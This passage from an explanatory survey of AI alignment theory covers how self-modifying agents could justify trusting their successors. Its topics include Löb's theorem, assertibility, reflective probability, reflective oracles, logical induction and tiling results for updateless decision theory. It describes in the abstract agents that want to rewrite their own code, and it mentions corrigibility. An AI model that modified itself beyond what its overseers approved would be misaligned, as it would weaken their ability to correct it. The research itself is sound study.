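Löb's theorem means that this can't be done in HOL alone, so Fallenstein and Kumar added the assumption that there is a *large cardinal*, an infinite size so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. With this assumption they constructed a model of HOL within HOL. Every theorem of HOL is true in the model, so if φ has a proof, φ is true there. They also had to show that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it. Their software constructs a proof of this for each φ, and HOL4 checks the proof, so users don't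 have to trust the software.

This goes up only one level, since the proofs it covers can't use the large cardinal. To go further, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which let them implement *model polymorphism*, a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. They had produced a tool for reasoning about such systems but were still some way from a verified self-modifying agent. Their work does show that the approach can work when written out in enough detail for a machine to check.

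### Weaker arithmetic and laxer tests

The logician Dan Willard weakened arithmetic until Gödel's second theorem no longer applied. His *self-verifying theories* can prove their own consistency. They take subtraction and division as basic, where Peano arithmetic has addition and multiplication. Such a theory can still establish that 2 × 6 = 12, by dividing 12 by 6, but it doesn't prove that every two numbers have a product. The usual proof of Gödel's theorem relies on operations like multiplication always giving an answer, because it uses them to manipulate encoded proofs. The consistency result also covers only a restricted style of proof, in which one can't freely use an earlier result as a step in a later argument.

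This is an exception to the rule that theories can't prove their own consistency, but it doesn't help the parent much, because a consistent theory may still prove false statements. The parent would also have to restrict its successor to an arithmetic that can't prove every two numbers have a product, even though it is building the successor to get a better reasoner.

The agent could instead keep the theory but use two tests for action. For acts in the outside world, it would still need a proof that the act leads to the goal or to the null outcome. For changes to its own code, it would need only a proof that the new version will apply the same two tests. It could prove this by reading the new code, without the soundness schema.

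Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected this as dualist, because it treats the agent's thinking as separate from the physical world. Suppose the timetable program can either overwrite itself with new code or install the same code on a second machine and give that machine control. The trains would run identically, but the second plan would have to pass the stricter test. The laxer test could also allow changes with bad physical effects, such as a new search routine that applies both tests perfectly but overheats the processor.

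An agent with only one test for everything could still use a looser one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine with an assistant that proves theorems for it in the same theory. The Löbian obstacle keeps the machine from relying on the assistant, so it has to fetch each proof and check every line, although it knows how the check will turn out. A natural remedy is to let a proof of □A, the statement that A is provable, permit any act that a proof of A would permit.

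That solves the assistant's problem, but Weaver pointed out cases it doesn't cover. In an example Cameron Freer suggested, the machine proves "A or □A". Either half would be enough to permit the act, but the machine may not be able to prove either one by itself. The machine can't be allowed to ignore all the boxes, because removing them can turn a true sentence into a false one. For instance, Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the boxes, that becomes the false sentence "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

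*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) gives a looser test for accepting successors that works for a simple line of them. Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants every program in the line to take the chocolate. Under the obvious rule, a program accepts a successor only if it has a proof that the successor and every program that could follow it will take the chocolate. A program with this rule can't accept a copy of itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

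Under the new test, a program is *good* if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good. Suppose a program takes the chocolate and accepts another program exactly when there is a proof that the other program is good. It is easy to prove that this program is good, because its rule guarantees the required proofs. So it accepts a copy of itself. It only has to prove that the proofs will exist, not that they will be correct.

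This definition refers to itself, as Fine(x) did in the earlier failed repair, but it doesn't make every program good. A program still has to take the chocolate, and a proof can substitute for the truth only when it concerns later programs. Anyone who accepts that the theory is sound can infer that each proved statement is true, one program after another, and conclude that every program takes the chocolate, though the programs themselves can't do this. Payor also described the method as brittle, because it rejects a program that accepts successors on a proof that a proof of goodness exists, even though that seems just as safe. Payor noted that somebody had suggested the basic idea thirteen years earlier.

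### Assertible instead of true

Weaver proposed a more general test, which uses the notion of a sentence being *assertible*. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal theory. One might object that this is too vague to reason about. Weaver replied by giving axioms for it, including these:

- If φ, then φ is assertible.
- If φ → ψ and φ are both assertible, then ψ is assertible.
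- "For every n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when φ(n) is assertible for every n.

The logic has no axiom that if φ is assertible, then φ, even though it sounds obvious that nothing false could have a perfect justification. Weaver considered such an axiom circular because it would guarantee that every justification is correct, including those that use the axiom itself. The logic is also *intuitionistic*, so one can't assume that each sentence is either true or false. Showing that a sentence can't be false is therefore not enough to prove it.

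Peano arithmetic can be extended with the axioms for assertibility and a further axiom that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Every line of a proof is assertible because the axioms are assertible and each step leads from assertible sentences to another assertible sentence. Löb's theorem doesn't cause a problem, because the system can't infer φ from "φ is assertible".

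The machine can now act when it has proved that the relevant sentence is assertible. If its assistant has proved A, then A is assertible. If the machine has proved "A or □A", then A is assertible whichever of the two holds.

The system also addresses cases like the Goodstein sequences, where a theory proves each instance of a general claim but not the claim itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory T could always infer "for every n, φ(n)" from "for every n, there is a proof of φ(n)". Weaver showed that no consistent theory can do this if it includes Peano arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. Let φ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If φ(n) is true, T proves it by calculation. If φ(n) is false, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves that there is a proof of φ(n) for every n. If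 T could then infer that φ(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

Weaver's system can't draw that conclusion either, but it can prove that φ(n) is assertible for every n. By the third axiom in the list, "for every n, φ(n)" is then assertible. So the system proves that its own consistency is assertible, though not that it is consistent.

One concern is that the machine might act on something false. Weaver proved that if the arithmetical axioms are sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible. It also never proves that it is assertible that a false sentence is assertible, and so on for any number of layers. The layers matter because each generation adds one. If a successor acts on a proof that it is assertible that its action is safe, its parent can conclude only that it is assertible that this is assertible. An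 agent that starts an endless line of successors therefore needs a rule that works for any number of layers.

The more serious objection is that the machine is still acting on a statement it can't turn into a fact. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, by Weaver (2025), suggests that this gap is rather wide. Weaver used the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" to show that assuming "0 = 1 is not assertible" leads to a contradiction. It would follow in ordinary logic, but not in intuitionistic logic, that 0 = 1 is assertible. Even so, a reasoner that uses this system can never rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible.

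The 2025 system has a rule that lets one conclude φ after proving that φ is assertible. The rule doesn't help the parent, because it can't be applied when the proof rests on a temporary assumption. The parent approves the design before the successor has proved anything, so its argument has to begin by assuming that the successor writes x and y.

### Knowledge without introspection

Philosophers and economists have their own logics of knowledge and belief, whose rules they regard as features of an ideal reasoner. Ahrenbach (2024) pointed out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that several of the best-known ones conflict with Löb's theorem if the reasoner can consider sentences that refer to themselves. The most common logic of belief assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction and that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it (*positive introspection*).

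If we read □ as "the agent believes", the argument for Löb's theorem still works. The agent never believes 0 = 1, so the sentence "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is trivially true. The logic proves that sentence, and under its assumptions the agent believes everything the logic proves. So the agent believes the sentence, and by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1.

Ahrenbach proposed two logics in which the proof of Löb's theorem fails. Neither includes positive introspection, so an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. In the stricter logic, an agent that believes φ cannot also believe that it doesn't know φ, while in the other it cannot know that it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach thought these modest agents were more realistic than the usual idealized ones, which seems right.

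But giving up positive introspection isn't enough. In both logics, whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows whatever the logic proves. An argument about assertibility in Weaver's 2025 paper applies equally to this kind of knowledge. Let K be the sentence "the agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, K would be true, so the agent would not know K. Therefore the agent does not know K. This is what K says, so we have proved K. But the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows K, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't use positive introspection, so both logics are inconsistent even without it if the agent can consider K, and Ahrenbach insisted that a reflective agent should be able to consider sentences that refer to themselves.

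*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) describes a consistent alternative for an agent that reasons about arithmetic. Everything the agent knows in that system is true, but the agent doesn't know this general fact about itself. The proof of K uses that fact, so it no longer follows that the agent knows K. However, a parent needs to know the fact to approve a successor like itself. If the designer lets the parent use it, the parent is one step up the ladder from any successor it can approve.

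### How the approaches meet the four requirements

Infinite descent, parametric polymorphism and assertibility come closest to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted from trust between agents, but none fully meets all four of their requirements.

| Requirement | Infinite descent | Parametric polymorphism | Assertibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely tiling trust | Yes, with a new theory each time | Yes, for goals that divide into time steps | Only with a rule for any number of layers |
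| Coherent quantified belief | No, it proves each ψ(n) and also that some ψ(n) is false | Not in the strict form | Yes for what is assertible, no for what is true |
| Reflective trust | No, T₀ vouches only for later theories | Partly, with κ − 1 in place of κ | The system proves its theorems assertible, but not true |
| Naturalistic trust | Only towards machines that use later theories | As much as the agent has in itself | As much as the agent has in itself |

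Weaver showed that no theory of this kind can meet the strict form of coherent quantified belief, so it would be unfair to reject parametric polymorphism for not meeting it. T(κ) leaves some general truths unproved, as Peano arithmetic does, whereas infinite descent adds a general falsehood. Parametric polymorphism looks like the better choice for a railway, because safety divides naturally into days and every theorem about the trains is true.

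The agent's own position is less satisfactory, because only someone outside the system can see that κ may be any number (in parametric polymorphism) or that the machine will not act on a false sentence of arithmetic (in assertibility). If a designer gave the agent this knowledge as an axiom, the agent would be reasoning in a stronger system with the same problem.

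## The view that self-trust should be a matter of probability

Infinite descent, parametric polymorphism and assertibility all still rely on an agent that acts on proofs. People seldom act that way. For example, someone who uses a pocket calculator has no proof that it works, but has good reason to think it is nearly always right. The agent in the register example doesn't need certainty either, because the stakes make acting worthwhile at any confidence above about 98 per cent.

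Perhaps a parent should ask only that its successor's conclusions be reliable to within a small margin. One contributor to *Seeking Collaborators*, a LessWrong discussion, had lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

### Why an average is harder to trust than a proof

The obvious way to make self-trust probabilistic is to let an agent take an action when it has proved that the action's expected payoff is high enough, but this rule fails when someone else chooses which actions to propose.

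Suppose an agent accepts any act worth at least $20 on average. One act pays $50 if a coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The agent hasn't seen the coin, so the act is worth $30 to it and passes the test. But a component inside the agent has seen the coin and proposes the act only when the coin has landed tails. The agent then gets $10 every time it accepts, even though the calculation that came with each proposal was correct by the agent's own probabilities.

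Proofs don't have this weakness. If an agent has a sound proof that an act is safe, the act is safe no matter who proposed it or why. An average covers a range of cases, and anyone who knows which case is actual can pick out the bad ones. The agent could protect itself by treating the proposal as evidence about the coin, but only if it knows how the component chooses. A parent usually builds a successor because the successor will know things that the parent doesn't.

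It would be better to let the successor judge acts by its own estimates. A successor that has seen tails values the act at $10 and turns it down. The parent then needs a *deference principle*, a rule for adopting the opinion of an expert or of one's future self. For example, if the successor will value an act at $20 or more, the parent should too. If the successor reasons as the parent does, the parent needs beliefs about probabilities like its own to apply such a rule, and this brings back the problem of self-reference.

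### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that no consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Such a definition would let the language express "this sentence is not true". Logicians usually respond by discussing the truth of one language's sentences in a richer language, or by letting some sentences be neither true nor false.

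In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz tried probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for the probabilities a reasoner assigns to the language's own sentences.

P(φ) is the probability that the system assigns to the sentence φ. As *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* explains, P is *coherent* if it comes from a weighting of models, which are complete ways things could be. P(φ) is then the total weight of the models in which φ is true. The weighting uses only models in which the system's axioms hold, so every theorem has probability 1 and every sentence the axioms refute has probability 0.

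No coherent system can know its own probabilities exactly, though this would also be ideal. Such a system would be certain that P(φ) is 0.7 if P(φ) were 0.7. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1", which logicians can construct in the same way as Löb's sentence L. If P(G) were 1, the system would be certain that P(G) is 1, and so certain that G is false, which makes P(G) 0. If P(G) were less than 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which makes P(G) 1.

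The 2013 result weakens the requirement a little. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A system for which P(φ) is 0.7 is then certain that P(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and in every other interval around 0.7, however narrow. But it can't be certain that P(φ) is exactly 0.7.

To see how this avoids paradox, take the sentence W, "you assign me a probability below 30 per cent".

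- If P(W) were 0.2, the system would be certain that P(W) lies between 0.1 and 0.3. It would then be certain that W is true, and P(W) would be 1. The same goes for any value below 0.3.
- If P(W) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(W) lies between 0.3 and 0.5. It would then be certain that W is false, and P(W) would be 0. The same goes for any value above 0.3.
- If P(W) is 0.3, every interval the system is certain of has numbers on both sides of 0.3, so W remains open. The system can give a 30 per cent chance to P(W) being a tiny bit under 0.3, and a 70 per cent chance to its being 0.3 or a tiny bit over. This makes the probability of W 0.3, as it should be.

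Christiano and his co-authors proved that some coherent P satisfies the weakened requirement for every sentence. For each coherent P, they considered the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true interval statement about P. A fixed-point theorem from topology then shows that at least one P belongs to its own set.

This proof gives no method for finding P, and no program could compute it, so the result describes a logically omniscient reasoner rather than a machine. P gives probability 1 to everything Peano arithmetic proves and 0 to everything it refutes. A program that could compute P even roughly could therefore tell the two groups apart, which logicians have proved impossible.

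The weakened requirement also has an odd consequence for G. P(G) has to be 1, since any lower value leads to a contradiction as before. The system is therefore certain that P(G) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. But it is also certain of G, and so certain that P(G) is less than 1. It must then be certain that P(G) falls short of 1 by an amount greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n.

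*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent P of this kind gives all its weight to *non-standard* models, in which there are extra "whole numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. The system therefore shares the fault of infinite descent, because it is certain that each particular number has some property and also certain that some number lacks it. It can also fall into a probabilistic form of procrastination. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead gives some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities, which leaves no single number to use for them when calculating expected payoff.

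A parent would need more than accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. It would have to believe that a reasoner like itself has them, and *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that it can't. If P meets the weakened requirement, P gives probability 0 to the statement that P is coherent and meets it. A short argument with G shows why:

1. Suppose that the system assumes it is coherent and meets the requirement.
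2. If P(G) is less than 1, the system can infer from its assumption that it is certain of this.
3. So it can infer that it is certain of G, which means that P(G) is 1 after all.
4. On the assumption, then, G is false.
5. But P(G) is 1, so the assumption has probability 0.

The researchers had hoped for a small positive probability, which the system could then raise by learning. Conditioning on evidence, the standard method of learning, never changes a probability of 0. A parent of this kind would be certain that a successor with the same probabilities lacked self-knowledge that it actually had.

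### Löb's theorem doesn't carry over

Löb's theorem has no counterpart for beliefs of this kind, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. Its proof uses the fact that a theory that proves φ also proves that it proves φ. The corresponding step fails when □φ is read as "P(φ) is at least 0.9". If P(φ) is at least 0.9, a probabilistic system is certain only that P(φ) is above 0.9 minus some small amount. That amount can be made as small as one likes, but the proof works only if it is zero.

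A counterexample rules out any other proof of a probabilistic Löb's theorem. Suppose that the system can prove that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It proves that 0 is not 1, so it can prove that P(0 = 1) is less than 0.9. It can then prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would turn this into a proof of 0 = 1, which the system refutes. The corresponding argument about provability fails in Peano arithmetic, which can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

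The failure of Löb's theorem only removes an obstacle. A parent should want about nine in ten of the sentences with a probability of 90 per cent to be true, rather than all of them, and the theorem's failure doesn't give it any reason to expect that. It also needs probabilities that a machine can calculate.

### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano used a similar idea in 2015 to describe agents that reason about one another. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. Alan Turing studied programs that consult an oracle about ordinary programs, for instance whether they ever stop. Answering the same questions about programs that consult the oracle requires a stronger oracle, and so on up a ladder much like the ladder of theories. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, so it removes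 the need for a ladder.

The questions have the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, show why the random answers matter. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than a half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle flips a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly a half, and a random answer is then allowed.

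An agent with such an oracle can represent a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself. In a penalty shoot-out, for example, the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker picks and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side, so each has to predict someone who is predicting them. To learn how the other behaves, each must at least start by giving the other's true behaviour a positive probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the grain of truth problem and describes reflective oracles as a very general solution, but adds that agents based on them still have several major limitations.

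Reflective oracles make progress on naturalistic trust. AIXI has to reason about the world from outside, but a parent with a reflective oracle can treat itself and its successor as two more programs in the world. However, it can also ask the oracle what the successor will do in any situation and get the answer at once, even if the successor would take a long time to work it out. This gives the parent the foresight that it should lack under Vinge's principle. Reflective oracles are a good way to study ideal reasoners in games, but they don't show how a parent with limited time could trust a successor whose actions it can't look up.

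The 2025 paper keeps this idealisation but changes the oracle. Its agents predict their own future actions and observations by averaging over all the programs that might be producing the history so far, with more weight on shorter programs. The new oracle answers questions only about the predictions of that average, while the original answers them about any program.

| | Original reflective oracle | Oracle in the 2025 paper |
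|---|---|---|
| Programs that never give an output | Assigns them an arbitrary probability of outputting 1 | Leaves them out of the predictions |
| Planning | Over an endless future | A fixed number of steps ahead |
| Agents with different starting weights | One oracle can serve them all | Each set of weights needs its own oracle |

Meulemans and colleagues proved that their oracle exists, that the agents' predictions come to match the truth in any world within a very wide class, and that the agents' behaviour approaches the best response to their own beliefs. But accurate self-prediction is not enough for self-trust, since a chess player might predict perfectly that it will panic and lose its queen. No machine could run these agents, because they still depend on an oracle.

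### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI replaced the oracle with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences nobody has yet proved or refuted, and improves those probabilities over time.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. Every day a separate program proves a few more theorems, which settles some of the bets. The traders are also programs, and any trading rule is allowed if it runs reasonably fast and its orders change smoothly with prices. The prices count as a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

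For example, let the sentence for day n be "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7". The market has to price these sentences long before anyone can calculate the digits. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of them are true. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader that kept buying would get rich, and if it stayed at 20 cents, a trader that kept selling would. So the price has to approach 10 cents, unless some fast program finds a better way to predict the digits.

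To set the prices, the algorithm lets one more trader into the market each day, gives every trader a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders would earn almost nothing, whichever unsettled sentences turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the orders change smoothly as prices change. The algorithm is far too slow to be useful, but an ordinary computer could run it in principle, whereas it could not run the 2013 system or an agent with a reflective oracle.

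It also handles self-reference. Suppose the sentence for each day is "today's price for this sentence is below 30 cents". If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy; if it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore settles towards 30 cents, as in the 2013 result, but now it is calculated.

A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic can't prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it eventually assigns high probability to bounded versions of that claim. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns to "no proof of a contradiction has fewer than f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. This is true even if f grows so fast that the probability gets close to 1 long before any computer could check all the proofs. The probability it assigns to full consistency approaches a value strictly between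 0 and 1.

The theorem that matters most to the parent concerns the inductor's opinion of its own later prices. It needs some notation:

- Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, and Eₙ is an average calculated from the prices on day n.
- f(n) is some later day, which the inductor can work out by the time it arrives.
- φₙ is a sentence for each day n, and pₙ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A fast program must be able to write down φₙ, and to calculate pₙ from the prices so far.
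- Hₙ measures whether the later price will be above the threshold. It is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is pₙ or less, and 1 if that price is above pₙ by at least a small margin δₙ. In between, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.
- Tₙ is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.

The *self-trust theorem* is then:

Eₙ(Tₙ × Hₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Hₙ) − εₙ, where the error εₙ shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

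Suppose that today the inductor assigns a 40 per cent probability to the price of φ being above 90 cents next year. Ignoring the margin and the error, the theorem implies that it assigns at least a 36 per cent probability to the price being above 90 cents *and* φ being true. So conditional on next year's price being above 90 cents, it gives φ a probability of at least 90 per cent. An algorithm can satisfy this principle of deference to its future self without access to its later price or the computation that will produce it.

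The gradual rise in Hₙ prevents paradoxes because a sharp cut-off would let a sentence like W flip between true and false at the threshold. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the inductor never has to prove that a high price makes a sentence true. The LessWrong article *Löb's Theorem* reports that the Löbian obstacle became much less important to researchers once they had logical induction.

Still, the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It applies to the same algorithm run for longer, whereas a parent may want to install a different algorithm. The error eventually shrinks, but the theorem doesn't give a date by which it will be small, and for a very unlikely event the error may be larger than the event's probability. The theorem also doesn't limit the total error over a long line of successors. It allows an error of 1/n² on day n, in which case the errors from day 1000 onwards add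 up to about 0.001, but it also allows an error of 1/n, in which case their sum is infinite.

### A restricted tiling theorem

The self-trust theorem is about beliefs, but an agent also has to act. Sam Eisenstat proved a result that partly extends self-trust from beliefs to actions.

On each turn, Eisenstat's agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. A known, computable function assigns a payoff between 0 and 1 to every infinite sequence of actions. Later actions affect this payoff less and less, so the proof rescales the payoff each turn to keep the choice from becoming trivial. Using a logical inductor whose traders can see its past actions, the agent estimates the payoff of taking each action now and then carrying on as usual. It picks the action with the higher expected payoff.

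Suppose the agent can let another program, B, make its next few choices. B is fast, and its choices don't depend on what is happening. The theorem is that for any fixed number of steps, the agent eventually expects to do at least as well by choosing for itself as by letting B choose, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

The theorem needs a premise. On each turn, the payoff the agent expects from "whatever I do next" must approach the payoff it expects from the particular action it in fact takes. This has to hold even if its last few actions had been different. With the premise, the proof runs as follows:

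1. By the premise, the agent expects as much from "whatever I do next" as from the action it will actually take.
2. It picks the better action, so it expects at least as much from that action as from B's.
3. So it prefers its own choice to B's for one step.
4. What it expects now is also, in the limit, what it now expects to expect next turn. So it can imagine being one turn further on, make the same comparison there, and carry the result back.
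5. Repeating this extends its preference to two steps, then three, up to the fixed number.

This seemingly harmless premise can fail. For example, an environment might simulate the agent, predict which action it will take, and penalise only that action. The agent learns that its reward will be 0 whatever it does, yet it may expect a reward of 1/2 from each of the two actions considered individually. Such an agent would have good reason to change itself. Even in ordinary environments, the premise requires sensible expectations about a past in which the agent acted differently, but an agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes. Rewriting its own code is an extreme case, since most agents will have done so rarely or never.

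A bigger limitation is that B has to choose blindly. The proof replaces "what B would do" with B's actual sequence of 0s and 1s, which the agent can compute. If B responded to its surroundings or used the inductor's own future prices, the agent couldn't compute that sequence and the proof would fail. So the agent compares itself only with programs simple enough for it to simulate. The timetable program could conclude that it does better than a fixed list of departures, but not that it should hand over to a program that watches the weather. The theorem therefore leaves out the cases where Vinge's principle applies, which are the ones that made the problem hard.

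The payoff also depends only on the agent's actions. The agent can therefore later calculate what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, but nobody in its world can respond to a prediction of what it will do. This excludes cases like the threat to punish a broken contract, where an agent may want to change itself because others can foresee its behaviour. Theorems about updateless agents address such cases.

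Limited memory also causes problems. If the agent keeps an exact record of only its most recent actions and assumes that before then it did what it usually does, its future self will eventually forget that B was ever in charge. The agent then can't rely on that future self's opinion of how the switch went, so its self-trust extends only as far as its exact memory.

Finally, the number of steps has to stay fixed. For c steps, the premise must hold for each of the 2ᶜ ways the last c actions could have gone, which is about a thousand ways for ten steps and a million for twenty. Each expectation eventually becomes accurate enough, but if the number of steps grew from turn to turn, there would always be new expectations, and they might never all be accurate enough on the same day.

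The exposition of the theorem compares this to swimming to a distant island. A swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept going would reach it, but still stay on the beach because there is a small chance of stopping at each stroke. These doubts hardly matter for a short swim. If the island keeps moving further away, the swimmer needs more and more confidence that they will continue at each stroke, and the theorem does not guarantee that this confidence grows fast enough.

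## The view that self-trust means having no wish to change oneself

The self-trust theorem for logical induction is about what an agent expects of its later beliefs. Demski and colleagues instead define trust in terms of choices, so that one agent trusts another if it has no wish to modify it. By this definition, the timetable program trusts tomorrow's version of itself if none of the edits it could make tonight looks better than leaving the code alone. To judge that, it only has to compare expected payoffs, so it doesn't need the soundness schema.

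Abram Demski gave up the Löbian approach partly for this reason. He considers maximising expected payoff a better model of agents than acting on proofs, and thinks it is a mistake to look for a proof that every action is safe. He would rather prove that the system as a whole has certain safety properties, prove that those properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes a related result, Payor's lemma, can replace Löb's theorem there.

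The definition uses the payoffs the parent expects, so a parent with false beliefs can trust a successor that will do badly. A parent that doesn't care what happens trusts every successor, since no change looks like an improvement to it. A parent's lack of desire to change its successor is therefore evidence that the successor is good only if the parent has sensible goals and beliefs.

Demski and colleagues had four uses in mind for theorems about this kind of trust:

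- AI to AI: if a system has a safety property, will its later versions keep it? Even designers who don't intend a system to edit itself would like to know that it has no reason to try.
- Agent to agent: a theory of rational choice that recommends switching to a different theory is in a sense inconsistent. This turns out to be a strict test, and causal decision theory fails it.
- Human to AI: if people built AI systems to a given design, would they have cause to wish they had built something else? Demski and colleagues thought this might matter even more than the AI-to-AI case, because it bears on which safety properties are worth preserving.
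- AI to human: an AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In these terms, the system trusts the people, because it has no wish to interfere with what they decide.

They thought tiling theorems were far from giving practical advice on any of these, and started with idealised agents because those are the easiest to study.

### Updateless decision theory

The theorems are about agents that follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under most decision theories, an agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed and then chooses the best act. A UDT agent instead chooses the act it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in.

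Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *counterfactual mugging* illustrates the difference. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows all this.

An agent that sees heads and updates has no reason to pay the $10, because the $100 is no longer on offer. But Omega can foresee the refusal, so this agent gets nothing on tails either. An agent that pays loses $10 half the time and gains $100 half the time, for an average gain of $45. Before the toss, the updating agent doesn't trust its later self, so it would like to rewrite itself as an agent that pays, and should be willing to spend up to $45 on the change. An agent that follows UDT already pays, so it has no reason to make this change.

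Some philosophers deny that this settles how to act. They hold that which policy is best to have and which act is best now are separate questions, so someone who has seen heads can wish to be the sort of person who pays and still be right to refuse. Demski replies in *Coherent Care* that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. Demski also suggested judging a decision procedure as a designer would, by putting it into the problem and seeing how well it does on average. Paying is better by that standard.

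He admitted that UDT has a drawback. It needs a *prior*, the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything, and a decision problem doesn't specify one. Causal decision theory needs only the agent's present beliefs and options. It is hard to say what a real agent's prior is, or which mathematical truths it should include.

### The button game

A *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Dai's original version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. After an observation o, it picks the action a with the highest value of

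E(payoff | I respond to o with a),

where E is the average according to the agent's prior.

Dai noticed that this can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody offers the agent a red button and a green button. After the agent presses one, the person erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and offers it both buttons again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green twice, $5 if it presses red twice, and nothing for one of each. It remembers these rules throughout.

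Let q be the probability the agent assigns to its other choice being green. Pressing green is then worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars, so red is better when q is below one third. If the agent's prior gives its other choice an 80 per cent chance of being red, it values red at $4 and green at $2. It presses red in both rounds and gets $5 when it could have had $10.

The problem arises because the agent knows which round it is in. If the rounds looked identical, a single response would determine its choice in both, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

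In 2010 Dai proposed UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It picks the policy π with the highest E(payoff | my policy is π) and then follows it. The button game has four policies, and the best is to press green in both rounds.

A UDT 1.0 agent might well want to change itself in this game. If it could press green in the first round and rewrite its code to press green in the second, it would expect $10, compared with $4 from pressing red. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude games like this one.

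### Two short proofs

A tiling theorem also has to exclude worlds that punish agents for leaving their code alone. Demski and colleagues did this by assuming that the world is *fair*, meaning that success depends on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. It is fair to penalise agents for walking east, since they can walk somewhere else, but not because their programmers used C++ instead of Python.

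The formal version pairs each policy π with an *effective policy*, eff(π), which looks the same from outside but contains no self-modification. Suppose that under π a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron so that it will wave at noon. Under eff(π), the robot makes the same movements with the iron but doesn't rewire itself, and it still waves at noon. *Policy Fairness* is the assumption that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected payoff.

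Theorem 1 is that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification. Then eff(π) includes none.
2. Since there is no self-modification left to remove, eff(eff(π)) is just eff(π). So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy.
3. By Policy Fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected payoff. So for every self-modifying policy there is another that is just as good and leaves the code alone.

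The theorem doesn't rule out ties. An agent that is indifferent between the two policies might still change itself, so a designer who wants it to leave its code alone would have to add a tie-breaking rule.

Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 settles every response in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a decision it will make later. A timetable program using UDT 1.1 would have to work out tonight how to respond to every possible pattern of snowfall, and Vinge's principle is that real agents can't do that.

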